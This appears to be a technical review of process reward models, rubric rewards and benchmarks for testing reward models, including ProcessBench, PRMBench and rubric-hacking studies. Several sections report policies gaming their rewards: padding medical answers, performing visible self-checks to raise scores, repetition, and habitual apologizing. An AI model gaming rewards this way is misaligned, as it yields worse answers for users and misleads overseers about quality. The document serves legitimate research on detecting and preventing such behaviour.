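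Promise is the natural quantity to reward if only the answer matters, and validity if people will read the traces.

### How the combining rule reverses a ranking

Suppose a PRM scores two four-step traces for the same problem. The steps of trace A score 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and those of trace B score 0.75, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.75.

| Rule | Trace A | Trace B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.74 | Tie |
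| Last score | 0.90 | 0.75 | A |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.70 | B |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.30 | B |

If these two traces formed a group, GRPO would give the preferred one an advantage of +1 and the other −1. Changing the rule from the last score to the minimum would reverse the update, even though the PRM's scores stayed the same.

The right choice depends on what the scores measure. If each score is the chance of reaching the answer from that point, the last one draws on the most information, and trace A has recovered from an earlier low score. Multiplying these scores would count the same uncertainty several times. If each score is instead the chance that a step is valid given that all earlier steps were, the product is the chance that the whole trace is valid, which is how Lightman and colleagues defined their trace score.

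Length also affects the result. A trace of 40 steps that each score 0.98 has a product of 0.45, while a trace of five steps that each score 0.9 has a product of 0.59. The minimum therefore ranks the longer trace higher, while the product ranks the shorter one higher. The product is right if the scores are accurate, since 40 small risks of error add up to a large one. But if the PRM never gives a score above 0.98, even to steps that are certainly correct, the product penalizes long traces even when they contain no errors.

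The minimum and the product are also sensitive to a single scoring error. If the PRM wrongly gave one sound step in trace B a score of 0.2, the product would fall from 0.30 to about 0.08. The mean is less sensitive, but high scores on three good steps can offset the low score on a step with a fatal error.

In practice, how the step scores are combined can matter less than these examples suggest. Gadetsky and colleagues found that using the last step's score worked marginally better than multiplying the scores when choosing among finished solutions, even though their PRM had learned to score steps for validity. One likely reason is that a PRM's input includes everything up to the step it scores, so an early mistake can lower the later scores too.

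### Ranking steps by expected success

Most PRMs learn by classification. If a step has the label c (1 for valid, 0 for invalid) and the PRM predicts a probability p that it is valid, the loss is

−[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)]

Each step contributes its own term to the loss, and no term relates one step's score to the next. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, proposed learning how the steps rank against each other instead. Their Process Q-value Model (PQM) gives each step a score Q, the log-odds that an ideal policy would reach the correct answer from that step.

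Their main theorem says how Q should change along a trace. Suppose the next step is correct 90% of the time, and the chance of success is 95% after a correct step and 10% after a wrong one. Before that step, the chance is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 86.5%. A correct step raises it by 8.5 points and a wrong step lowers it by 76.5. Repeating the argument gives the full order:

later wrong steps < earlier wrong steps ≪ the problem alone < earlier correct steps < later correct steps

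The large gap comes from assuming that a good policy nearly always continues correctly, so a correct step barely changes the expected outcome, while a wrong one changes it a lot.

PQM's loss adapts the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings, and adds a margin ζ between correct and wrong steps. For a single pair of steps, a loss of this kind reduces to −log σ(Q_correct − Q_wrong − ζ), which has the same form as the *Llama 2* loss. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reuses PQM's loss with ζ = 4. On the log-odds scale, a gap of 4 is the difference between, for example, an 88% and a 12% chance of success.

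Li and Li tested PQM by using it to choose among solutions written by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model. On 500 MATH problems, accuracy was 51.4% with PQM, compared with 39.8% with a classification PRM.

This ranking orders steps within a trace, but a trainer needs to compare scores across traces. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linking Process to Outcome* that adding a constant to every score in a trace leaves the order of its steps unchanged, so scores from different traces may not be on the same scale. GRPO cancels the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores, but it doesn't cancel a constant that differs from trace to trace. Li and Li's own theory supports comparing two traces only when they share a correct beginning.

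### The chance of a first mistake

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, conditional reward modelling (CRM), gives every score the same meaning in every trace. The model predicts h_t, the probability that step t makes the correct answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has. The chance that the whole trace avoids such a mistake is then

S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)

If the scores in the two-trace example are values of 1 − h, trace A has S = 0.15 and trace B has S = 0.30. In reinforcement learning, the reward for each step is log(1 − h_t). The rewards for trace A are −0.05, −0.11, −1.61 and −0.11, which add up to −1.87, the logarithm of its score. Each reward is therefore the step's exact contribution to that logarithm.

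Training uses the final answer and the position z of the first mistake. For a trace with a correct answer, the loss is −log S. For a trace with a wrong answer, it is

−log(1 − S) − log[h_z (1 − h₁) … (1 − h_{z−1})]

The first term lowers the score of the whole trace, and the second attributes the mistake to step z. If trace A were correct, its loss would be 1.87. If it were wrong and the mistake were in step 3, the two terms would be 0.17 and 0.38, because the model already rates that step as likely to be wrong.

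The team retrained the earlier methods on the same data and used each to choose among solutions by Llama-3.1-8B. The results are averages over five group sizes from 8 to 128, for reward models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. GSM-Plus is a set of school arithmetic problems.

| Reward model | 3B: GSM-Plus | 3B: MATH | 8B: GSM-Plus | 8B: MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 66.4% | 50.6% | 67.0% | 45.8% |
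| Classification PRM | 67.4% | 54.7% | 68.5% | 48.5% |
| PQM | 68.5% | 54.6% | 66.7% | 49.7% |
| CRM | 68.3% | 55.7% | 68.6% | 50.2% |

PQM's large advantage over classification disappears here, and CRM's advantage is under two points in every column. Some of CRM's small lead may come from the combining rule, because the team used the product of the step scores for CRM but the minimum for PQM and the classification PRM, following the original papers. CRM's advantage was larger in beam search, which uses the reward model to compare unfinished solutions and keep the best. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model and 100 samples, CRM reached 64.1% on MATH, PQM 61.1% and the classification PRM 60.1%.

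The 3-billion-parameter CRM needed the positions of errors to choose well from many candidates. Without any positions, it chose a correct solution 47.0% of the time from 8 candidates but only 38.2% of the time from 128, which is worse than a majority vote. Using positions for a tenth of the wrong traces raised its accuracy with 128 candidates to 47.6%, and using positions for all of them raised it to 56.6%.

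The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 2024 with these rewards. On six benchmarks, it averaged 48.5% with CRM alone, 43.7% with the verifier alone and 49.7% with both. Training with PQM or the classification PRM gave about 37%, partly because those policies learned to repeat themselves. The size of CRM's lead over the verifier is uncertain because about two thirds of it comes from two tests with 30 problems each. On the 500 MATH problems, the lead was 1.6 points.

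Replacing log(1 − h) with 1 − h lowered accuracy on MATH from 77.8% to 71.4%. Taking logarithms of the other two models' scores did not bring them up to CRM's accuracy, so CRM's advantage does not come only from the scale of its scores.

CRM scores steps by how likely they are to lead to a correct answer, and it counts any trace with a correct answer as free of mistakes. This is a weakness because the loss raises the score of every step in such a trace, including false steps that happened to do no harm, such as two errors that cancel so that the trace still reaches 10.

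### Mistakes that a later step repairs

CRM's product can only fall as a trace gets longer, so a policy that catches its own slip gets no credit for doing so. Gan and colleagues replaced the single probability with two. A *break* probability α is the chance that a step spoils valid reasoning, and a *repair* probability β is the chance that it resolves an earlier error. If p is the chance that the reasoning is currently valid, the next step changes it to

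p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β

Suppose p is 1 before the policy writes "17 × 24 = 398", and that step has a break probability of 0.9, so p falls to 0.1. If the next step corrects the product, with a repair probability of 0.9 and no risk of a new error, p rises to 0.91, whereas under CRM it could not rise above 0.1 at this or any later step.

The model learns from step labels where they exist and from final answers elsewhere, which works because the final p depends on every earlier step. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K, and for each trace with step labels they used three labeled only by final answer. Their 4-billion-parameter model beat a 7-billion-parameter PRM from 2025 by an average of 5.6% in beam search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning.

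Not penalizing corrected errors suits a policy that checks its work. But a trace with a corrected error can then score as high as one with no errors, so a trainer who cares about efficiency would need a separate penalty.

### A checklist for the reasoning

A PRM's scores come without reasons, and "valid" has no clear meaning for a step in planning a letter or weighing up advice. Written criteria offer another way to score the parts of a trace. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, build a checklist for each prompt by giving GPT-4o a preferred and a rejected response and asking what the better one took into account. During training, a judge scores the reasoning on each item from 2 to 10, in steps of two. If s is the average, the checklist reward is

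c = max(0, (s − 6)/4)

An adequate trace, with an average of 6, therefore earns nothing, and a perfect one earns 1.

Good reasoning and good answers tend to go together. In the team's data, the correlation between checklist scores and answer scores was between 0.46 and 0.50. Simply adding c to the answer reward would partly pay for the same thing twice, so the method pays only for the surplus:

max(0, c − αr)

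Here r is the answer's reward from an ordinary reward model, and α is a running average of c/r, so αr is the reasoning score expected for an answer of that quality. Suppose α is 0.6 and two answers both earn 0.7. A trace with c = 0.5 gets a surplus of 0.08, and one with c = 0.75 gets 0.33, so the checklist separates two traces whose answers earned the same reward. The surplus is never negative, but the trainer then subtracts the group's average, so a trace without a surplus is still penalized relative to one that has it.

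Liu and colleagues trained five policies of 3 to 8 billion parameters. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the checklist-trained policies beat policies trained on the answer reward alone, with wins exceeding losses by 8 to 11 points. Rewarding the surplus instead of the full checklist score made a difference of 2 to 9 points, which was much of the gain in some models and little of it in others. They also report that a checklist written for each prompt worked better than one general checklist or a single overall score for the trace. None of these tasks had answers that a program could check.

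### Crediting criteria to single steps

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assign each rubric item for a mathematics solution to the step it concerns. They first examined 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B and found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in solutions with incorrect answers were right. *EP-GRPO* had measured the same problem for answer-only rewards.

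Their rubrics list good practice on the problem, known errors, and optional extras such as a second method. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics for 16,000 problems by comparing its own correct and flawed solutions. Good practice can raise the score by at most 0.8 in total, errors can lower it by at most 1.0, and extras can raise it by at most 1.0. Each total is divided equally among the items of that kind. If a rubric has four items for good practice and two for errors, a step gains 0.2 for meeting a good-practice item and loses 0.5 for making one of the errors.

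The trainer then compares each step's rubric score with the scores for the same step number in the other traces. As in GRPO, it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. It adds the result to the advantage from the answer. In a correct trace with an answer advantage of +1.0, a false step that scores 1.2 standard deviations below average gets −0.2, so training discourages that step and still reinforces the others.

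Comparing steps by position is the weak point. If one trace uses substitution and another multiplies the equations, their third steps may have nothing in common, and the comparison then partly rewards having the easier work at that position. But Xie and colleagues found that training collapsed without this normalization.

On six mathematics benchmarks, the method beat a single rubric score per trace by 3.6 points with an 8-billion-parameter policy and by 2.8 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. On AIME 2025, the share of traces with a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%, while the share stuck in self-correction loops fell from 48.1% to 26.5%. The policy trained on a single score had apparently learned to check its work visibly because doing so increased its reward. The judge found no errors in any correct trace from the step-trained policy, a result so clean that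 the judge may have missed some.

### Cheap criteria and a missed critical one

Rubrics are biased towards responses that say more. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 12,956 rubric items for medical and scientific prompts. Items that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that require it to be accurate or to leave something out carried 8.6%. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead.

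After training on such rubrics, Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024, satisfied 42.5% of inclusion items, up from 27.6%, but a slightly smaller share of the other items. On medical prompts, three strong judges preferred the trained model 85.8% of the time when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model 78.4% of the time without it. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

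The way the items are combined makes this worse. Most rubric rewards are weighted sums, and with these, as with averages, high scores on easy items can make up for a low score on a hard one. Under the checklist reward above, a trace that scores 2 on the most important of five items and 10 on the rest earns 0.6, more than the 0.5 earned by a trace that scores 8 on all five.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the effect in medical advice, with Qwen3-4B as the policy. After training on a weighted sum, the policy earned 32.1% of rubric points, up from 26.6%. But its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which test whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1% to 26.0%. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

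The team detected the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as rephrasing an answer changed it.

### Criteria that must hold together

ProRubric, the proposed fix, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer gets credit for a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. For yes-or-no verdicts, this is the same as taking the minimum or the product within the group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit regardless of the rest of the answer.

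The rule changes how much a policy gains from meeting an easy criterion. If a group has three criteria and the policy meets the other two with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, meeting the third earns on average only 18% of the group's weight. The policy gains far more by completing a nearly finished group than by meeting some of the criteria in several groups.

| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Rubric points |
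|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1% | 26.6% |
| Weighted sum | 26.0% | 32.1% |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1% | 30.4% |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9% | 33.8% |
| ProRubric | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3% | 35.1% |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9% | 33.5% |
| One overall score for the checklist | 36.7% | 34.9% |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, while shorter answers recovered almost nothing. The way the criteria are combined therefore causes part of the damage. But ProRubric remains far below the untrained model, because the group scores are still added together and extra material still raises the total.

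The table also shows that two alternatives worked as well as strict joint criteria. One gave partial credit within groups of criteria, and the other had a judge read the whole checklist and give one score. In all three methods, no criterion adds points independently of the others. Joint criteria also bring back the old problem of identical rewards. When all criteria were in a single group, every response received the same reward in about two thirds of the response groups.

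ProRubric needs a judge to check several requirements in one verdict, and judges are weak at this. Mahmoud and colleagues analysed 53,447 cases in which the training judge had wrongly credited a criterion. The most common mistake, at 32.9%, was accepting a response that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

### Letting the answer check limit the step scores

*VeriGate* uses step scores more cautiously. If a group contains both correct and wrong answers, the method trains on the verifier alone. It uses the PRM only when every answer in the group is wrong. Such groups are common. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from 2024, failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems before GRPO training and on 39.9% after one pass of it.

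In those groups, VeriGate does not combine the step scores into one number per trace. Each step gets the sum of its own score and all later ones, so that it earns credit for what it leads to. The trainer subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. If traces A and B formed a group and both had wrong answers, the result would be:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
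|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| A, advantage | +1.42 | +0.26 | −0.84 | −1.08 |
| B, score | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| B, advantage | +1.42 | +0.50 | −0.41 | −1.27 |

As intended, trace A's second step gets less credit than trace B's, despite its higher score, because a bad step follows it. But position has a larger effect than quality. Early steps have more scores left to add up, so they get positive advantages, while the last steps get negative ones. Trace A's final step is sound but gets a lower advantage than the bad step before it. A longer trace also accumulates larger sums, so the rule favours adding steps. Subtracting the average for each position, or dividing each sum by the number of steps in it, would reduce this bias.

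The paper argues that the method resists reward hacking because shifting or scaling all the sums equally leaves the advantages unchanged. This is true of the sums but only partly true of the PRM's step scores. If a policy found a style that raised every step's score by 0.1, the sum for the first of four steps would rise by 0.4 and the sum for the last by 0.1, so the advantages would change.

The paper reports that average accuracy across six benchmarks rose by about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The gate confines the PRM to groups where it cannot overrule a correct answer. But those groups come from the hardest problems, where the PRM is least reliable. On the harder of the paper's test sets, many correct traces got low PRM scores. Because VeriGate gives no signal when every answer is correct, it can't train a policy to prefer the better of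 two correct traces.

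## Testing whether scores track reasoning quality before training

Before starting reinforcement learning, a developer can check a reward model for weaknesses like those of VeriGate's PRM by having it score traces whose faults people have already marked, or traces with faults added on purpose. These tests need far less compute than a training run. They measure different abilities, so a reward model can do well on one and badly on another.

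### Pairs of right and wrong answers

The most common test is ranking accuracy on labelled pairs, such as the correct and incorrect solutions in RewardBench's Reasoning category. A scorer that solved each problem itself and checked only the last line of each trace would get 100%, but it could only guess between two correct traces. High accuracy on such pairs therefore shows that a scorer can identify correct answers, which a verifier can already do.

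The labels also poorly reflect the quality of the reasoning, especially on hard problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematics experts check solutions written by twelve language models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K (school arithmetic), 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. In a right–wrong pair from Omni-MATH, the trace labelled better would therefore contain a mistake about half the time. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may reach right answers through sounder reasoning.

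Pairs in which both answers are correct avoid this problem, but then someone has to decide which trace is better. Human experts agreed with only about 90% of the model-generated labels on the Thinking Reward Model's validation pairs. The Thinking Reward Model's own accuracy was only slightly lower, so the test can hardly distinguish a good scorer from one that always agrees with the experts. A score of 97% would suggest that the scorer had learned the labelling model's biases. Accuracy can also change when the traces come from a different policy.

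### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench is a more direct test. It contains 3,400 solutions, and the scorer has to identify the first wrong step in each or report that there is none. Only the first mistake counts, because later steps are hard to label. For example, if a solution finds x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but starts from a false value.

Zheng and colleagues began with equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Models divide their text into steps very differently, so a language model first redivided each solution without changing the wording. Three annotators with doctoral-level expertise then looked for the first error, using a reference solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more annotators and discarded the solution if no three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of solutions during annotation, so the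 benchmark probably lacks many of the cases that are hardest to judge. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three annotators had all agreed on only 47.8%.

The score, called F1, combines two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of flawed solutions in which the scorer finds the exact first error, and b is the share of sound solutions that it passes. F1 is low if either share is low, so a scorer that passed every solution would get 0. On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct passed 96.3% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 19.0% of the flawed ones, which gives an F1 of 31.7.

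In 2024, the best existing PRM averaged 42.1 across the four problem sets. PRMs have improved a great deal since then. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, tested PRMs and general language models on ProcessBench and on a new set of 3,595 solutions in science and logic, scored in the same way. The three language models at the top of this table reasoned at length before answering:

| Scorer | ProcessBench | Science and logic |
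|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 28.7 |
| VersaPRM (8B) | 51.5 | 34.1 |

The top score of 84.4 is below the 87.9 that Zheng and colleagues measured for OpenAI's o1-mini in 2024. The comparison also leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

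Every scorer did much worse outside mathematics, and their ranking changed. VersaPRM, which was trained on several subjects, has the lowest ProcessBench score in the table but beats Universal-PRM on science and logic. A developer training a policy on chemistry therefore can't choose a PRM by its results in mathematics. The PRMs' most common failure was missing an error. On flawed solutions in science and logic, the four best PRMs missed the first error 52.7% of the time on average and wrongly flagged an earlier step 22.7% of the time. The four best language models missed the first error 26.6% of the time and wrongly flagged an earlier step 28.6% of the time.

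Some steps are wrongly flagged because they are scored too early, since an odd-looking idea may prove useful ten steps later. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built a PRM that scores each step using the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. In their analysis, adding the later steps cut the share of cases with the first error in the wrong place from 37.6% to 15.7%. Their 14-billion-parameter model scores 75.8 on ProcessBench, and their 4-billion-parameter model scores 74.3, not far behind a 72-billion-parameter PRM. Using later steps requires no extra generation when the reward model scores finished traces, as it does in GRPO.

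It is less clear that finding errors makes a PRM more useful. In the best-of-eight test by Gadetsky and colleagues, all the PRMs did about equally well. This table sets some of those results beside the same PRMs' ProcessBench scores, which come from three different papers:

| PRM | ProcessBench | Accuracy, best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 60.4% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 60.8% |
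| Gadetsky and colleagues' unsupervised PRM | 48.4 | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 60.6% |

The ProcessBench score more than doubles from top to bottom, while the accuracy of the choices stays flat. The choices could have been more accurate, because at least one of the eight solutions was correct for 69.1% of problems. The accuracy may stay flat partly because a policy's wrong answers often differ from its right ones in ways that even a crude scorer can detect. Step labels matter more for the ProcessBench score. Gan and colleagues found that their break-and-repair model beat an ordinary PRM trained in the same setup by 9.2%, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on many more step labels, did best overall.

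ProcessBench also treats all error-free traces as equal, so a scorer could get full marks without being able to distinguish a concise proof from a repetitive one.

### Altering the problem or the trace

A tester can also make one known change to a trace and compare the scores before and after. The score should barely move if only the wording changes, and should fall if the change breaks the logic.

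PRMBench tests whether process reward models (PRMs) can detect broken logic. A language model inserts particular kinds of errors into solutions, and people check that each error is of the intended kind. Zhang and colleagues list results for many PRMs, including Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 71.0 out of 100 on the tests of soundness but only 49.0 on detecting redundant steps. The larger version of GPRM scored 77.6 and 69.5.

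In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) altered the problem as well as the solution. They scored 32 solutions per problem before and after each edit and measured the absolute change in score. Deleting the problem statement changed the scores least. Replacing the numbers in the problem with random ones changed them much more, particularly on GSM8K. Cutting steps from the solution also had a large effect, which was greatest when only the final answer was left.

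They then measured how well the models chose the best of eight solutions when given the edited inputs. The figures are average accuracies on four mathematics benchmarks. The two Skywork PRMs chose among solutions from a strong 7-billion-parameter policy, and the two Llama models chose among solutions from a weak 1-billion-parameter policy.

| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama 8B, whole solutions | Llama 8B, steps |
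|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model, one solution | 64.4% | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Unaltered | 66.2% | 66.7% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Problem deleted | 66.0% | 65.8% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of steps deleted | 65.5% | 66.2% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Second half of steps deleted | 64.2% | 64.3% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Problem swapped for another | 65.2% | 64.4% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is coherent, not whether it follows from the problem. The results also fit a milder reading, that a scorer can often reconstruct a missing problem from the solution, which usually repeats the problem's numbers and goal. If the problem is present but its numbers have changed, the solution is wrong for it, and a good scorer should change its score. If the problem is replaced with a different one, all eight solutions are wrong, so choosing among them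 should be close to chance, as it was for the Llama models.

Deleting the problem did take away about a quarter of what the Llama models had gained by choosing among eight solutions. Without the problem, they may have been unable to reject solutions that flawlessly solve a misread version of it. None of these edits isolates that failure, but a tester could do so by changing one number consistently throughout a correct solution while leaving the problem unchanged.

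### Edits that leave the answer unchanged

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested whether edits that don't affect a solution's correctness still change its score. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write 5,000 solutions, half of them with a deliberate mistake in the middle, and kept 4,687. They then edited these in three ways: padding them with restatements and needless checks, reordering steps that don't depend on each other, and adding phrases such as "clearly" or "by definition".

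The table shows how strongly each PRM's scores correlated with correct answers, how much padding and reordering lowered that correlation, and how many solutions' scores rose by more than 10% after each edit.

| PRM | Correlation before | Drop, padding | Drop, reordering | Gained, padding | Gained, reordering | Gained, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
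| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's scores had the highest correlation with correctness before the edits, but padding raised its scores most often. This fits its poor result on redundant steps in PRMBench. RLHFlow looks robust only because its scores had little relation to correctness even before the edits.

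Padding works through the combining rule. If a trace's score is the average of its k step scores, adding m new steps changes it by

m/(k + m) × (average of new steps − average of old steps)

Trace A from the earlier example has step scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. Adding four restatements that each score 0.95 would raise its average from 0.74 to 0.84, although the bad third step would still be there. The minimum would stay at 0.20, and the product would fall from 0.15 to 0.13.

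The effect of reordering is harder to explain. In Shihab and colleagues' plot for Math-Shepherd, the scores of flawed solutions tend to rise after reordering, while those of correct ones stay roughly the same. They attribute the effect to noise unrelated to correctness, but this pattern would be worse than noise, because a policy could raise its reward by reordering flawed solutions.

Some of the measured effect may come from faulty edits. In a sample of 500 altered solutions, human checkers found that 11.3% of the reordered ones no longer made sense. The team excluded the faulty edits it found, but only 6.3% of all solutions dropped out for any reason, so some faulty reorderings probably remained.

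The score also shouldn't always stay constant. Padding doesn't change the answer but makes the trace less efficient, so a reward that accounts for efficiency should fall. Correctness here means a correct final answer, so the correlations don't show how well a PRM ranks two traces that both reach the correct answer.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge writes reasons before its verdict, so a tester can check the reasons as well as the verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures *rationale consistency*, the share of people's reasons for a preference that the judge also gives. In one example, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that people preferred. People had given four reasons, including that the other response never named the game and broke the length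 limit. o3 gave three of these reasons, while o3-mini gave none and instead praised the preferred response's emojis and its heading, which described the ads as "Under 100 Characters".

The data come from HelpSteer3, a set of preferences that experts explained in writing. The team took 250 examples from each of four areas (general conversation, programming, science and multilingual tasks). GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, concrete reasons, and the team kept the examples with three to seven reasons. The judge under test lists its five most important reasons. A language model then matches these with the experts' reasons, using each reason at most once so that one vague remark can't count several times.

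The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4, but the measure understates how well the models did. Where people gave seven reasons, a list of five can score at most 0.71, and a judge gets no credit for finding a real flaw that people overlooked. The measure still distinguished models that ordinary accuracy could not, such as o3 and o3-mini.

The results hardly depended on which model did the matching. Scores from Qwen3 Plus and DeepSeek-R1 were almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.983). The ranking of judges was also similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons by different annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.85. So the measurement is repeatable, but it covers only the reasons a judge writes down, and a judge could reach its verdict first and produce plausible reasons afterwards.

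Wang and colleagues also used the measure to train judges with GRPO. The reward is zero if the verdict is wrong. If it is right, the reward is higher when the reasons that match people's come earlier in the judge's list. For example, if people gave four reasons and the judge's first and third match, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the third and fourth match, it is (1/3 + 2/4)/4, or 0.21. A judge built on Qwen3-30B-A3B and trained this way reached 82.0% accuracy on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% when the reward depended on the verdict alone. On RM-Bench the gain was smaller, from 84.9% to 87.1%.

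Rewarding only verdicts made the reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, consistency rose to 0.37 and one-sided praise almost disappeared. On creative writing, consistency ended at 0.25, barely above the untrained judge's 0.24, so most of the improvement did not carry over to new material.

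The policy trained with the better judge scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, compared with 62.0% for the one trained with the verdict-only judge. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. All of these results are for ordinary responses. A long reasoning trace may have dozens of faults, and people would probably agree less on which ones matter.

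### When one model checks another

Language models do much of the labelling in these tests, as they did for the Thinking Reward Model's data. Checking the labels with a different model is of limited help, because high agreement can mean either that both models are accurate or that they share a bias. For example, if two judges are each right about 80% of pairs and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair but are still right about only 80%.

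Showing the judge each pair in both orders controls only for order bias, so a judge biased toward confident prose will still prefer it in either order. A second judge from another developer can reveal biases specific to one model family, but not biases that both models acquired from similar training text.

Human labels are the strongest control. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how much they add. The team labelled 49 judge-written critiques as sound or flawed, then had other models do the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 73% correctly on its own and 92% when it compared each critique's main points with a human critique of the same responses. For GPT-5 mini, the human critique raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. The sample is small, but the gains amount to 9 and 18 more critiques labelled correctly.

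Wang and colleagues compared models' critiques with human critiques and estimated that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct preferences and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with a flawed critique. They also had Gemini check solutions to MATH problems against reference solutions, and it almost never found invalid reasoning behind a correct answer. In ProcessBench, human experts found a wrong step in 18.8% of correct-answer solutions to MATH problems. Different models wrote the two sets of solutions, which may explain much of the difference, but Gemini may also have missed errors that a careful mathematician would catch.

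Experts also disagree, and some questions have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models make the same choices as experts within 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) repeated the test with three newer models and found two near chance and one below it. These results bear mainly on judgments about plans, such as whether multiplying the three logarithm equations was a good way to start, because the test used research proposals rather than reasoning traces.

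## Testing the reward under training pressure

In a fixed test, the reward model scores traces that already exist. During training, the policy keeps generating new traces, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An error too rare to affect the test result can therefore become common if it raises a trace's score.

Suppose a PRM gives blank replies a score of 0.9 and everything else 0.4, and the policy writes a blank reply once in a million attempts. A test on 5,000 of the policy's traces would almost certainly include no blank replies, so the PRM would pass. But under the best policy with a KL penalty, an output's relative probability increases exponentially with its score, as in *Chasing the Tail*. With a penalty weight of β = 0.03, blank replies become about 17 million times as likely relative to other replies and make up about 95% of that policy's output. Real training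 uses only sampled outputs, so it would approach this extreme gradually, perhaps through shorter and shorter replies, or never reach it.

Only some reward model errors harm training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score does no harm. The harmful errors favor something the policy can learn to write. In one case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to apologize and kept doing so until training collapsed.

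### Rising scores and falling quality

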